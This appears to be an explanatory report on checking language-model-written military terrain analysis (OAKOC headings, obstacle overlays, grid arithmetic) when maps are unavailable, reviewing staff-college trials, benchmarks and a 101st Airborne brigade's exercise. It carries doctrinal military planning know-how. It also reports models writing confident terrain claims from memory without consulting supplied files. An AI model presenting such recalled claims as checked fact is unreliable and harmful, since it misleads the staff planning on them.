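# Checking a language model's terrain analysis when maps and geospatial data are not at hand

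## The five terrain questions and the data that answer each

Terrain analysis is the part of military planning in which staffs judge how the ground helps or hinders each side, including who can see whom, where a force can move, what will stop it, and which places are worth holding. They have long worked from maps and aerial photographs, and for some decades they have also used software that computes slope and visibility. Some now have a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce similar text, write the first draft. The model will write a fluent page about a valley even if no one has given it a map. The page is harder to check than to write, because most of its statements concern heights, widths, soils and trees, and the staff may receive it when the network is down, the specialists are busy, or the only map at hand is a paper sheet at the wrong scale.

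How much a staff can check without maps or geospatial data depends on the content of each sentence in the analysis. Armies divide terrain analysis into five standard questions, so this section starts with those.

### Where terrain falls in the planning process

The U.S. Army manual *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (ATP 2-01.3, 2019) defines the process it is named for (IPB) as the systematic analysis of enemy, terrain, weather and civil considerations in an area "to determine their effect on operations". IPB has four steps. The staff first defines the operational environment by setting the limits of the area and listing what it does not yet know. It then describes how the environment will affect operations, evaluates the enemy, and works out what the enemy may do. Terrain analysis belongs to the second step, together with weather and the civilian population, and the staff uses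 the results when it drafts and compares its own plans.

The Army amended the 2019 manual in January 2021 and again in January 2024, by which time its title had become *Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (IPOE). Wade (2026), in *Change 1 (FM 3-0, 2025) SMARTupdate to AODS7*, a supplement to a commercial handbook of Army doctrine, still uses the January 2024 text. The older name is still widely used. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlespace* (2023) keeps the abbreviation IPB, as does *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* by Park, Shim and Kim (2026), two of whom work for South Korea's defense ministry and its defense research agency.

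The South Korean account also has four stages. Its first mapped product is an "Operational Area Analysis Map", which the staff uses to map the enemy's situation and then the enemy's likeliest plans. Park and colleagues want a language model to interpret the operation plan during mission analysis, and IPB to draw on several kinds of data alongside it. They warn that an imprecise IPB weakens the prediction of the enemy's plan, and that a maneuver plan based on that prediction may fail. A terrain error in step two can therefore lead to the commander being told with confidence where the enemy will come from.

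Geospatial intelligence cells generally do the detailed terrain work. The U.S. Army places these specialist teams at theater army, corps and division headquarters and in brigade combat teams. Battalions are not on that list, so their staffs have to rely on what higher headquarters sends down. This is one common way to end up with a terrain paragraph and no data to check it against.

### The five headings

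The U.S. Army uses the acronym OAKOC for the five military aspects of terrain: observation and fields of fire, avenues of approach, key terrain, obstacles, and cover and concealment. The U.S. Marine Corps orders the same five as KOCOA. This section illustrates them with an invented valley. A river runs through it, a road crosses the river at one bridge, Hill 310 stands north-west of the bridge, and a wood lies to the south-west.

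Observation is the condition of weather and terrain that lets a force see people, equipment and important features. A field of fire is the area a weapon can cover effectively from a given position. Both depend on line of sight, an unobstructed straight line between observer and target. A staff judgment might read: "From Hill 310 a platoon can watch the bridge and fire on vehicles crossing it." Ground the platoon cannot see is dead space, which changes whenever the platoon moves.

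An avenue of approach is the path that an attacking force takes to its objective or to key terrain. The U.S. Marine Corps definition adds that the force is "of a given size". Size matters because a valley that a company can move through may be too narrow for a brigade. "A mechanized battalion can reach the bridge along the valley floor east of the river" is a complete judgment. If it didn't include the size of the force, it would be hard to say what would prove it wrong.

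Key terrain is any place whose capture or retention gives a marked advantage to either side. A bridge might be key terrain, for example, because tanks can cross nowhere else in the brigade's area. Some key terrain is decisive, meaning the mission fails without it. Commanders designate decisive terrain themselves, so a draft that applies the label to a hill the commander has not designated is wrong, even if the hill seems to qualify.

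An obstacle is a natural or man-made obstruction that disrupts, fixes, turns or blocks an opponent's movement. An example of a claim about an obstacle is "The river will stop tracked vehicles everywhere except at the bridge." Steep slopes and wire hinder soldiers on foot more than vehicles, while swamps and dense forest usually hinder vehicles more.

Cover is protection from fire, and concealment is protection from observation. A bunker in plain sight provides only cover, and tall grass only concealment. A judgment that distinguishes them would be, "The wood will hide a company from drones but will not protect it from artillery." Drafts that treat the two as a single property of the ground usually lack an assessment of one of them.

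### The overlay, the classes of ground and the width of an avenue

The main graphic that terrain analysis produces is the modified combined obstacle overlay, which this report calls the obstacle overlay. The basic version combines everything that impedes movement (the U.S. Army lists built-up areas, slope, soils, vegetation and water) in one map layer. The modified version adds avenues of approach, key terrain and the corridors through which units can pass.

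The overlay sorts ground into three classes. Unrestricted terrain puts no limit on movement. Restricted terrain slows a force, which must zigzag or detour and has trouble keeping its formation. Severely restricted terrain badly hinders a formation unless engineers improve the ground or the unit abandons its preferred methods, for example by driving in column or much more slowly. The classes depend on the force as well as the ground, so the same swamp can have different classes on two overlays. A force may still be able to cross severely restricted terrain, and the U.S. Marine Corps notes that forces have often achieved surprise by crossing supposedly impassable ground.

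The U.S. Army prints tables in an appendix for staffs without better information and calls them a last resort. In these tables, ground is unrestricted for armored and mechanized forces below a 30 percent slope, restricted from 30 to 45 percent, and severely restricted above 45 percent. Percent slope is the rise divided by the horizontal distance, times 100. Some of the tables define adjectives with numbers, so "good" concealment from the air means 50 to 75 percent overhead coverage and "fair" means 25 to 50 percent. Describing the wood's concealment from the air as good therefore implies at least 50 percent coverage, which a forester or a soldier who walked through last week could dispute.

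Slope alone does not determine the class of terrain. A gentle slope and a moderately dense forest may each leave tanks free to move but restrict them when combined.

An avenue of approach consists of mobility corridors, which are stretches relatively free of obstacles, and the staff sizes both to the unit. The typical corridor widths for a mechanized force are 6 kilometers for a division, 3 for a brigade, 1.5 for a battalion and 500 meters for a company. A brigade's avenue groups battalion corridors, and a battalion's avenue groups company corridors. The table that lists these widths also gives a spacing of 10 kilometers for a division's avenue, 6 for a brigade's and 2 for a battalion's. Its title calls these spacings maximum distances between corridors, but the column heading reads "approximate distance between terrain features". These are different measurements, and a reader or a language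 model could reasonably use either. Both manuals treat the numbers as approximate.

### Layers, heights and scale

Software called a geographic information system (GIS) makes obstacle overlays. It stores each kind of fact about an area (roads, soils, rivers, vegetation) as a separate layer and computes with these layers. The layer of heights, called an elevation model, is a grid with one ground height for each cell. A GIS computes slope from neighboring heights. It uses the heights along the straight line between an observer and a target to compute whether the observer can see the target.

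The spacing of an elevation grid limits the detail it can record. The U.S. Marine Corps illustrates visibility analysis with a 1:250,000 image of Afghanistan based on Digital Terrain Elevation Data Level 2, a standard military product with heights roughly 30 meters apart. The sample terrain table in both manuals mentions runoff channels 5 to 10 feet deep and about 20 feet wide, severe enough to restrict movement. A channel that narrow can fall between two grid heights and not appear in the data. This is one reason the U.S. Army wants reconnaissance to validate computer-generated products, and a language model's prose should need at least as much validation.

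A paper map has similar limits, which depend on its scale, the ratio of distance on paper to distance on the ground. At 1:50,000, a centimeter is 500 meters, so a battalion corridor is 3 centimeters wide and easy to check with a ruler. At 1:250,000, the same corridor is 6 millimeters wide and a company corridor is 2. Slope is harder to read. If contour lines are 20 meters apart in height and three intervals fit within 5 millimeters at 1:50,000, the ground rises 60 meters over 250. That is a 24 percent slope, which is unrestricted under the fallback limits. A fourth interval in the same space makes the slope 32 percent and the ground restricted, so a small reading error can change the class.

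For each of the five judgments about the invented valley, the table below lists the ground conditions it depends on, the data layers that would confirm it, and what a staff can settle without those layers.

| Heading | What must be true of the ground | Layers that confirm it | What the order, a paper sheet or a local person can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation and fields of fire: the platoon on Hill 310 can see and hit vehicles on the bridge | No ridge, trees or buildings stand in the way, and the bridge lies within weapon range | Elevation, vegetation height, buildings | Order: which weapons the platoon has. Sheet: distance, and any large ridge between. Local person: new buildings, tree growth |
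| Avenues of approach: the valley floor takes a mechanized battalion | About 1.5 km of passable width along the whole route, firm soil, no uncrossed stream | Slope, soil, vegetation, water, roads, bridge capacity | Order: the size and type of the force. Sheet: the narrowest point. Local person: which fields flood, and when |
| Key terrain: tanks can cross only at the bridge | The bridge bears a tank, and no ford or second bridge exists within the area | Water depth and banks, roads, bridge capacity | Order: whether the mission needs a crossing at all. Sheet: other marked bridges and fords. Local person: unmarked fords |
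| Obstacles: the river stops tracked vehicles elsewhere | Depth, current, banks or river bed defeat the vehicles in question | Water, soil, bank slope | Order: minefields and planned demolitions. Sheet: the river's course and rough width. Local person: depth by season |
| Cover and concealment: the wood hides a company but does not protect it from artillery | A dense canopy at this time of year, and no folds, ditches or cellars that would shelter the company | Vegetation type and canopy, elevation, soil | Order: the date, hence the season. Sheet: the size of the wood. Local person: tree species, recent felling |

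The last column is more useful for some rows than for others. A map sheet shows widths well and can reveal a large ridge. The order and an ordinary sheet don't establish soil strength, and they give a bridge's capacity only if an engineer annex or marginal note includes it. Local people know about floods and fords, but their experience is more often with tractors and cattle than with sixty-ton tanks.

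### Why a sentence is harder to check than an overlay

Under doctrine, the staff first draws the obstacle overlay, then uses it to write a terrain effects matrix, a table with a row of a few short sentences for each OAKOC heading. A language model without map data writes the matrix directly, so its table has the same form as the staff's but isn't based on an overlay.

One entry in the U.S. Army's sample matrix reads: "Generally flat terrain with brigade-sized mobility corridors between small villages." This is true only if the gaps between the villages are about 3 kilometers wide and the slope, soil and vegetation leave the ground open across the whole gap. The entry gives no figures for these conditions and does not name the villages. A reader can check a patch on an overlay against the slope layer for the same area, but to check this sentence, the reader must first work out which data it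 depends on and which places it describes.

The manuals themselves contain examples of errors that can occur when a terrain description is separated from its drawing. In the Army's sample matrix for a tunnel complex, the row on avenues of approach repeats three lines from the matrix for open desert, including the flat terrain and the brigade-sized corridors between small villages. This seems more likely to be a copying error than a description of the surface around the tunnel entrance, because nothing in the row makes clear that it refers to the surface. The U.S. Marine Corps reprints the desert matrix with small changes. The Army version puts a likely engagement area 1,000 meters north of "the major city", while the Marine version puts it 1,000 meters north of L'viv, which is in western Ukraine and not in a desert.

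People made both errors, and either would have been hard to make in a drawing, because a 3-kilometer corridor does not fit into a tunnel and L'viv does not appear on a desert map. A careful reader can still catch them without geospatial data, by comparing the tunnel row with the rest of its table and by knowing roughly where L'viv is.

Overlays also leave things out. They don't mark unrestricted ground, so a blank patch may be open country or ground that nobody has assessed. A printed overlay also doesn't show how old the soil data are. But a reader can see a blank patch and ask about it, whereas a reader can't tell from a paragraph alone that it has left out a ravine.

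### Recalled, supplied and computed claims

When a sentence does not show its evidence, the next most useful thing to know is where its claim came from. A claim in a model's draft has one of three origins. A recalled claim comes from the model's training and has no source in the prompt (the text the staff gave the model). A supplied claim repeats something in the prompt, such as the order, an annex or other data. A computed claim is one the model worked out from supplied figures.

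If a model writes "The river is about 60 meters wide at the bridge" and the order doesn't give the river's width, the model is giving the figure from memory. Only outside evidence can test it, such as a map, a photograph, or an account from someone who has been there. Asking the model again helps a little, because answers that range from 40 to 90 meters reveal random error. But a systematic error pushes every answer in the same direction, so ten matching answers don't rule it out.

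"The bridge carries vehicles of up to 40 tons" might be a supplied claim. Checking it means comparing it with the line in the engineer annex, which takes a minute and needs no knowledge of the ground. This does not catch errors in the annex itself, and reference documents do contain errors. The U.S. Army's horizon-distance table gives 34.7 nautical miles for an eye 3,200 feet up, but 63.7 for 3,100 feet and 65.7 for 3,300 feet. A model that copied the 34.7 from its prompt would have followed the staff's instructions and still given a wrong figure.

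Distances and directions are the usual computed claims, and most start from grid references. A military grid reference names a 100-kilometer square by letters and then gives a position inside it by digits, the first half for the distance east and the second half for the distance north. Six digits fix a point to within a 100-meter square. Suppose Hill 310 is at 421758 and the bridge is at 430746, in the same lettered square. The bridge is then 0.9 kilometers east and 1.2 kilometers south of the hill, and the straight-line distance is the square root of 0.81 plus 1.44, or 1.5 kilometers. Since each difference may be off by nearly 100 meters, the true distance is between about 1.36 and 1.64 kilometers. Anyone can redo this arithmetic by hand, but any error in the references carries over into the result.

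Real sentences mix the three. In "Hill 310, 1.5 kilometers north-west of the bridge, overlooks the crossing", the name comes from the order, the distance and direction come from arithmetic, and "overlooks" comes from neither. The name, distance and direction pass a check within a minute. "Overlooks" is still unchecked, although an error there could get a platoon killed, and it may look more trustworthy because the other parts passed.

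The origin of a claim can usually be found by searching the prompt. A claim is supplied if its name or number appears there, and computed if it follows from figures there. Any other claim is best treated as recalled. Asking the model to label its own sentences may speed up the search, but the labels are also model output and need the same test. Under a U.S. Army rule, staffs may fill gaps in their information with assumptions, provided the commander understands where an assumption stands in for a fact. A recalled claim belongs among those assumptions until someone confirms it.

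The time, people and data needed to confirm or refute a claim depend largely on its origin. A clerk can check a supplied or computed claim in a few minutes, which is a good reason to check those first. Checking a recalled claim can take anything from a glance at a paper map to a night patrol. Refuting a claim is also often much easier than confirming it. One place on the map where the valley narrows to 400 meters between cliffs is enough to rule out the battalion avenue of approach. To confirm the avenue, someone has to follow its whole length and then find out whether the fields will bear a tank in March.

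## A staff college test of AI-written terrain products (2026)

Officers at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, the school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that prepares majors for staff work, have tried using language models to write the intelligence part of a plan, including terrain. The fullest account is *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist, a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches tactics at the college, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student there with a degree in data science. Weist and Kepley call the model's terrain text accurate, but the article doesn't show that anyone compared it with a map.

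### Two students, four agents

The exercise covered mission analysis, the second of seven steps in the Army's planning process. In this step, which includes IPB, the staff studies the order from its higher headquarters and works out what the unit must do, with what forces, and on what ground. Fourteen students did the work by hand from the base order, its annexes, the commander's guidance and the manuals. Two others used Palantir's Vantage data platform to build agents, meaning language models with standing instructions and their own sets of documents.

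| Agent | Documents it could use | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | All scenario documents, doctrine, commander's guidance | Running estimates, tasks, constraints, facts and assumptions, risks |
| Intelligence ("IPOE Agent") | Intelligence annex, base order, doctrine | Obstacle overlay in words, key terrain, enemy templates, collection plan, intelligence gaps |
| Combined | Output of the two agents above | Timeline, problem statement, mission statement, criteria for comparing plans |
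| Briefing | Output of the other agents only | Slides |

The agents ran on what Weist and Kepley call GPT-4.1 equivalents, a class of model that dates from 2025. Hoping to avoid bias, Weist and Kepley had a different model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the agents' instructions.

The intelligence agent was not given a map sheet or an elevation model, so it could restate the annex's description of the ground but had to recall the rest. The briefing agent never saw the order or the annexes, so it had nothing to check a doubtful corridor against. If the intelligence agent put a corridor in the wrong valley, the error could reach the commander's slide unless a person checked the annex or a map.

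### What the percentages measure

The human staff took about 5 hours, although the parts that Weist and Kepley list (4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour on slides and half an hour of rehearsal) add up to 5.5. The two students took 2 hours, an hour to set up the agents and an hour to generate the products. The gap in labor may be much wider, since fourteen people working for 5 hours use 70 person-hours and two people working for 2 hours use 4.

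The agents' 2 hours include no stated time for checking. The comparison therefore favors the agents, because students check the ground as they draw an overlay on a map, while the agents' draft still needed checking. How much time the agents would still save after checking depends on how many recalled claims the draft contained, and the article gives no count of them.

Weist and Kepley rated the agents' brief at 60 percent equivalence to the human one, where 100 percent means an exact match. Without the slides that rely heavily on graphics, the figure rose to 90 percent, a gap that is hard to treat as a matter of presentation. The intelligence section scored 30 percent once graphics counted. Weist and Kepley describe no scoring rubric or independent raters and don't explain how they combined the parts. If the overall figure is a plain average over slides, the graphics-heavy slides made up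 at least a third of the brief, and half of it if they scored 30 percent like the intelligence section.

Equivalence is also a poor measure for terrain. If the annex gives the wrong load limit for a bridge and both the students and the agent copy it, they match and the score goes up. If the agent correctly describes a ford that the students missed, the score goes down. The study also found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students', which would count against the agents on an exact-match scale.

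The authors call the text of the overlay and the enemy templates accurate, a claim that does not rest on these percentages. They may mean that the text agreed with the intelligence annex. An annex usually contains the higher headquarters' account of the terrain, and an agent that restates it will produce sound sentences, which would be supplied claims. But an annex describes the ground at the scale of the headquarters that wrote it, and a subordinate unit needs to know about narrower corridors. The agent had to recall those or leave them out.

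They may instead mean that the text agreed with the students' overlay. This seems more likely, because they write that the agent's gaps and templates "aligned closely with human analysis". Agreement with the overlay would be better evidence than agreement with the annex, but it still wouldn't check the text against the ground. One of the five headings in the list of the agent's products is also unclear. Soldiers commonly use "AoA" for avenues of approach, but the article spells it out as areas of operation, so a reader can't tell whether the agent wrote about avenues of approach.

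### An obstacle overlay in words

The agent described the obstacle overlay and gave instructions for drawing it, but could not draw it. Weist and Kepley treat this as a weakness of the brief because commanders expect graphics. The lack of a drawing also makes the analysis harder to check.

In the invented valley from the previous section, an agent might write, "Restricted terrain along the west bank narrows the battalion corridor near the bridge." An overlay would show the boundary of the restricted ground, so a reader could measure whether 1.5 kilometers remain beside it. The sentence doesn't give that boundary, so a reader with a map must guess where the agent meant it to be and can test only that guess. If the corridor then measures 1.2 kilometers, the agent may be wrong, or the reader may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

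This suggests a check that needs only a paper sheet. Two officers separately draw the overlay from the text, then lay one drawing over the other. Where the drawings differ, the text has not made a definite claim, and somebody has to look at the ground or the data before anyone plans on it. A match shows that the claim is specific enough to check, though it may still be wrong. The staff college could have gone further with little extra work, because it had the agent's drawing instructions and a brief with graphics from fourteen students who had studied the same scenario. One officer could have spent an hour or so following the instructions, and comparing the result with the students' graphics might have given a usable measure of how good the terrain text was.

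A graphic from the agent would have given each claim a position, making it easier to refute for anyone with a map to put underneath. Without a map, the graphic would have been nearly as hard to check as the text. Drawing the claims would not have made them more accurate, since software can plot an invented corridor as neatly as a real one. Readers may also trust a clean symbol more than a sentence.

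### The same gap in other trials

Other trials ran into the same limit. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, adapted AIP, Palantir's platform for building AI tools, to draft courses of action for a battalion. They tuned a model on manuals and other military documents and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced workable plans for some of them, but they single out "the lack of robust visual graphic integration" as a failing. They studied plans rather than terrain analysis, so their results don't show whether terrain text is accurate. But a battalion staff has no geospatial cell, so if a plan arrives without graphics, it has few people to ask what the words refer to. They also report inconsistent outputs, which a staff can at least notice by asking the model the same question twice.

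The platform may not be the cause of the missing overlay in the April trial. *More than a buzzword*, from the U.S. military's media service DVIDS, describes a wargame that five students and instructors at the same college built in little more than a week with tools such as Vantage. The wargame's agent returned about a page and a half per turn, "to include visuals". Whether these were maps or charts is unclear, but the missing overlay could be partly due to how the two students set up their agents.

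Describing terrain to a model in words can also cause errors. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes agents built to help write exercise orders. Two of the team work at the staff college. When the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the layout in text alone, it often confused directions, misread where places lay relative to each other, or failed to connect terrain with movement. The paper gives no error counts. Full map images also worked poorly because they contained too much detail for the model. The team then wrote a program that draws a simplified obstacle overlay showing only the features relevant to the question.

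Hans and colleagues also changed the order of the work. The model first estimates where units will be on the map at a given time, and an expert approves or corrects those positions. The model then writes the paragraph on movement, which they regard as safe to automate if the positions are right. This is close to the doctrinal order, in which the overlay comes before the text. It also makes the human check quick, since an expert can see at a glance that a division is on the wrong side of a river.

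*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026), an article in the Army's *Field Artillery Professional Bulletin*, describes using Claude, a commercial model, in an intelligence exercise. Noll and McConnell's student group at the college had no intelligence officer. The students loaded the scenario documents into Claude and typed in forty reports of enemy activity word for word as the exercise released them, so that Claude could judge which of five plans the enemy was following. Claude produced written assessments and spreadsheets. The closest any described output comes to a map is an optional placeholder for mapping data in the template for one of the spreadsheets.

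Claude put the chance of an attack around Lop Buri in central Thailand at 60 to 65 percent, and of one at Tak Fa at 30 to 35 percent. The students thought Claude should have given more weight to the enemy's bridging equipment on the Tak Fa approach. The value of that equipment depends on what there is to cross, so the disagreement was partly about terrain. Noll and McConnell don't report which plan the exercise writers had chosen, so readers can't tell whose judgment was better. Their next version includes an agent for OAKOC terrain analysis, but they give no results for it.

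Their printed assessment also contains an error that anyone could have found without terrain data. It places an air-defense unit on the Lop Buri avenue of approach at 48QVM 567321. "48Q" is the zone between 102 and 108 degrees east and between 16 and 24 degrees north, and "VM" is a 100-kilometer square within it, in southern China just north of Vietnam. The position is more than 1,000 kilometers from Lop Buri, and Noll and McConnell print it without comment. Claude may have copied an exercise writer's mistake from one of the forty reports, or made the mistake itself. Searching the reports for the grid reference would show which.

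### The reply on over-reliance

Weist and Kepley raise the concerns that staffs may accept polished output too readily, that junior officers may lose skills they no longer practice, and that a well-organized text may hide choices a human staff would have argued over. They call these concerns legitimate in principle. They answer that humans validate the output, units train people to instruct the agents, and commanders keep the decision. They advise treating AI output with the same skepticism as any staff recommendation.

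This is a fair answer for a mission statement, because the reviewing officer can check the statement against the order. It works less well for terrain. A commander who doubts a staff officer's corridor can ask to see it on the map the officer used. The intelligence agent worked without a map, so a commander who questions its corridor gets more text. The authors call validation essential but don't specify who should do it, what source to check against, or how much time to allow. They expect the hours saved to go to framing the problem, ethical judgment and "visual integration". Only the last of these would test the terrain analysis, and only if it means drawing the overlay.

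*Accelerating Decision-Making*, by Weist, Kepley and Major Braxton Musgrove in Small Wars Journal, describes an earlier wargame at the college in which the model had a battalion of three companies hold down more than five enemy companies and keep 75 percent of its strength. The staff found this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning, and the model cited full air and artillery support. In reruns with weaker support, the figure fell to between 55 and 70 percent, which the article takes as proof that the original logic was sound. The reruns do show that the model responds sensibly to its inputs, but not that the loss figures are right. The method is weaker still for terrain, because nobody can adjust the setting for a ravine that the model has no information about.

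By June Weist had conceded more in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which he wrote alone about a two-week exercise in which agents played the corps above a student division. He warns of plausible errors even when the model has structured documents to work from, and of "voluminous but shallow products". Intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, averaged 20, leaving about seven times as much to check. Weist also counts it as a success that one Medical Service officer, with little background in targeting or intelligence collection, could produce guidance in both fields. The April trial had the same aim for intelligence work, and Noll's group turned to Claude because it had no intelligence officer. A staff that uses a model to replace a missing specialist also lacks the person best able to catch the model's mistakes.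 A brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute about its own use of AI, credited its section chiefs with finding the errors.

### Tests with a scoring key

Scoring a staff product properly takes a lot of work. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a project of the data company Scale AI, uses ten invented crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail items, all written by planning experts, to judge mission analyses. One language model grades what other models write. Four trained planners graded a sample of the same items and agreed only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. If trained planners differ that much when they grade against written questions, a single percentage with no rubric behind it is weak evidence.

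The best of twenty models got 62 percent of the items right. Across the models in the main comparison, briefs contained 47.5 percent of the required points on the operational environment and the threat. About six in ten failures were omissions, such as a ravine missing from a terrain paragraph. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took their items from the planning documents and doctrine, so a brief that repeated a wrong river width from those documents would pass. They also had no human-written briefs for comparison, so the test doesn't show how fourteen majors would have scored.

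The closest thing to a test against maps is *Mil-SCORE* (2026), by Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, two of whom work at the Army Research Laboratory. Experts wrote more than 100 questions about the orders and maps of one training scenario, and the team tried four models on 60 of them. GPT-4o scored highest, with 35 correct, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest, with 13. The team allowed each model only ten steps per question, and the wordier models often ran out, so the ranking reflects brevity as well as map reading.

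Palnitkar and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answered 75 percent of the questions that required several sources but only 40 percent of those that needed a single lookup. They attribute this to models answering the simple questions from memory without opening the files. A model drafting a terrain analysis may therefore write claims from memory even when it has the map, and it may be most likely to do so for the facts that look easiest.

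Mil-SCORE grades short answers. In one sample question, a model had to choose among three valleys for stationing troops, based on population. It picked Johnson Valley and also mentioned "wide-open fields of fire". The scoring compares the choice of valley with the experts' answer but does not check the remark about fields of fire, even though a terrain paragraph consists of claims like that.

As of October 2026, no published test appears to score model-written OAKOC text against a map, though an Army professional journal may contain one that general searches miss. The staff college is well placed to run one because its students already draw overlays for its exercises. An instructor with a map could mark each sentence of an agent's terrain text as right, wrong or too vague to place, and time the work.

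## An air assault brigade that kept planning over terrain with its staff (2026)

In April 2026 a whole brigade used language models in the field, unlike the two students at Fort Leavenworth, who worked in a classroom. The 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division, light infantry who can attack by helicopter, used them during ten days of mock combat at the Joint Readiness Training Center, an Army exercise area at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, used the models for mission analysis and for writing orders. He kept them out of the design of the plan because he thought they were poor at spatial reasoning. But mission analysis includes terrain analysis, so his reason for keeping the models out of plan design applies there too.

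### A bot for each staff section

Wright (2026), in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, gives the transcript of Bell's June 25 call with reporters. Bell had spent the year before his command researching AI and lethal autonomous systems at Duke University. He said on the call that his personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections had each built a bot, a language model that works from Army doctrine and the brigade's formats and procedures. Bell spoke of training the models on these documents. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) describes the staff feeding doctrine into them, which may only mean attaching files. In either case, doctrine contains definitions and tables but nothing about the hills and streams of Fort Polk, so facts about that ground had to come from the division's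 order, reports, the staff or the models' memory.

Bell said the bots' main benefit was speed. Once the division's order arrived, the brigade could send its battalions a warning order, a short notice that lets them start preparing, in under half an hour. The staff then had a little over four hours on average to wargame its plans. Bell said brigades at the center usually publish their defensive order at about the time the opposing force sends out its reconnaissance. His brigade finished its order 72 hours earlier than that. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* says the battalions were 72 hours ahead, but in the transcript Bell is comparing his brigade's order with the usual one. The battalions used the extra time for their own planning. They put in all their planned obstacles and more, and the defense held.

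The intelligence bot also processed more than 25,000 spot reports, short messages about what someone or something has seen and where. That is between one and two a minute, day and night, for ten days. Because each report is on file, a staff can check this work without a map by drawing reports at random and comparing each one with the bot's output. If the staff finds no bot errors in 300 reports, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent, which could still mean up to 250 mistakes in 25,000. Bell did not mention a check like this.

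None of these figures measures whether the brigade described the ground correctly. The exercise did test some terrain judgments in a way a classroom can't, because an opposing force was hunting for the brigade. Bell's command posts sat in gulches under trees and camouflage, and the opposing force never located them. But the staff had also replaced Wi-Fi with cables and moved the posts every 18 to 30 hours, so it's hard to tell how much the gulches helped. Bell also didn't say who picked the gulches.

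### The reason Bell gave

Bell's staff did not use the models to develop courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," Bell told the reporters, and so this work needs a skilled staff.

This is a commander's judgment. Bell described no trial in which a model drafted courses of action and the staff graded them, and he didn't name the models. The word "found" in the Breaking Defense headline is stronger than the transcript supports. His view deserves some weight because he may well have seen poor output during the year his brigade spent building the bots. Measuring the weakness would take questions with known answers, such as the distance between two towns, and he reported none.

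Three captains from the brigade's staff give a different reason in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The article describes a "recent" rotation at Fort Polk and was published on April 24, so it is almost certainly the same rotation. In the captains' account, the plans officer stood at the map with the commander and the operations officer and built the courses of action by hand. They say this takes tactical imagination, knowledge of doctrine, "terrain appreciation", an understanding of the enemy, and the commander's sense of how much risk to accept. They call keeping AI in a secondary role the correct relationship under doctrine and deny that it was a failure.

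If someone built a model that reasoned well about space, Bell's reason would no longer apply, but most of the captains' reason still would, because it depends on who is accountable for the decision. The exception is terrain appreciation, a skill that a model might or might not have.

Bell said the staff did use AI to "red team" its courses of action, which means attacking a plan to find its weak points. But a model that misjudges slopes will also misjudge a plan that crosses them. The captains describe a safer method. Their executive officer had a tool write pointed questions, such as what happens to the fire plan if the main attack breaches thirty minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting. This is safer because a poor question about a ridge wastes only a minute at the map, while a false statement about the ridge may get into the order.

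### Terrain work on both sides of the line

Bell called AI "extremely helpful" for mission analysis, the step in which the staff college's agent wrote its terrain text. The U.S. Army's *Geospatial Engineering* (2024) has separate tables of geospatial work for mission analysis and for the steps that deal with courses of action. A rule that allows models in mission analysis but bars them from the course-of-action steps therefore still lets them work on terrain.

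If Bell is right about three-dimensional space, the weakness matters in both places. Judging whether Hill 310 overlooks the bridge in the invented valley requires the same understanding of heights as judging whether a company can attack across the hill. An error in the mission analysis may also do more damage, because if the analysis leaves out a ford, planners who trust it won't draw up a course of action that uses the ford.

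The claim that the brigade's models wrote any terrain text is an inference, because neither Bell nor the captains say who wrote or checked it. The captains' examples suggest the models did not write it. One tool pulled tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines out of the division's order, and another extracted "mission analysis factors" from documents for the staff to refine, but the captains don't list terrain among these. A geospatial cell could also have drawn the obstacle overlay in the usual way. However, Bell said the intelligence bot helped the staff "visualize" its information and understand the operating environment, which IPB is meant to describe.

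On one reading, Bell's division of labor makes good sense. Much of mission analysis is finding things in long documents, and language models do that well enough to save hours. If the intelligence bot only restated the division's terrain paragraph, its text was easy to check. As at the staff college, the doubtful claims would be those about areas too small for the higher headquarters to describe. Planners who go back to the map to build their courses of action, as the captains' staff did, get a second chance to notice errors in those claims, even if they don't set out to check them.

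### Speaking the plan at the map

The captains' most useful idea for terrain is how they wrote the order. The staff had settled its concept for a defense by the twelfth hour of planning. The lead plans officer then put on a headset, stood between a whiteboard and a map, and talked through the plan, starting with terrain and routes, then covering objectives, firing positions and possible changes of plan. The intelligence and fire support officers interrupted to add details. After twenty minutes the staff gave the transcript to an AI tool that could follow the structure of an Army order, and thirty minutes later they had a first draft. The brigade produced three complete orders in roughly 23 hours each, so a draft at about the thirteenth hour left perhaps ten hours for corrections.

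The staff college's agent had no map, but the tool at Fort Polk worked from the words of officers who were looking at one, so every terrain claim in its draft should be a supplied claim. Someone without a map can check this by comparing the order with the transcript. Twenty minutes of speech is about 3,000 words, so the comparison might take one officer an hour.

Checking the order against the transcript takes two passes. The first goes from order to transcript and finds additions. Suppose the order puts the reserve in the wood south-west of the bridge because the trees will hide it. If nobody in the transcript mentioned the wood, the sentence came from the model and someone has to look at the map. The second pass goes from transcript to order and finds omissions, such as a plans officer's warning that the west bank floods in spring. A reader who does only the first pass can confirm every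 sentence in the order and still miss that the flood warning was left out.

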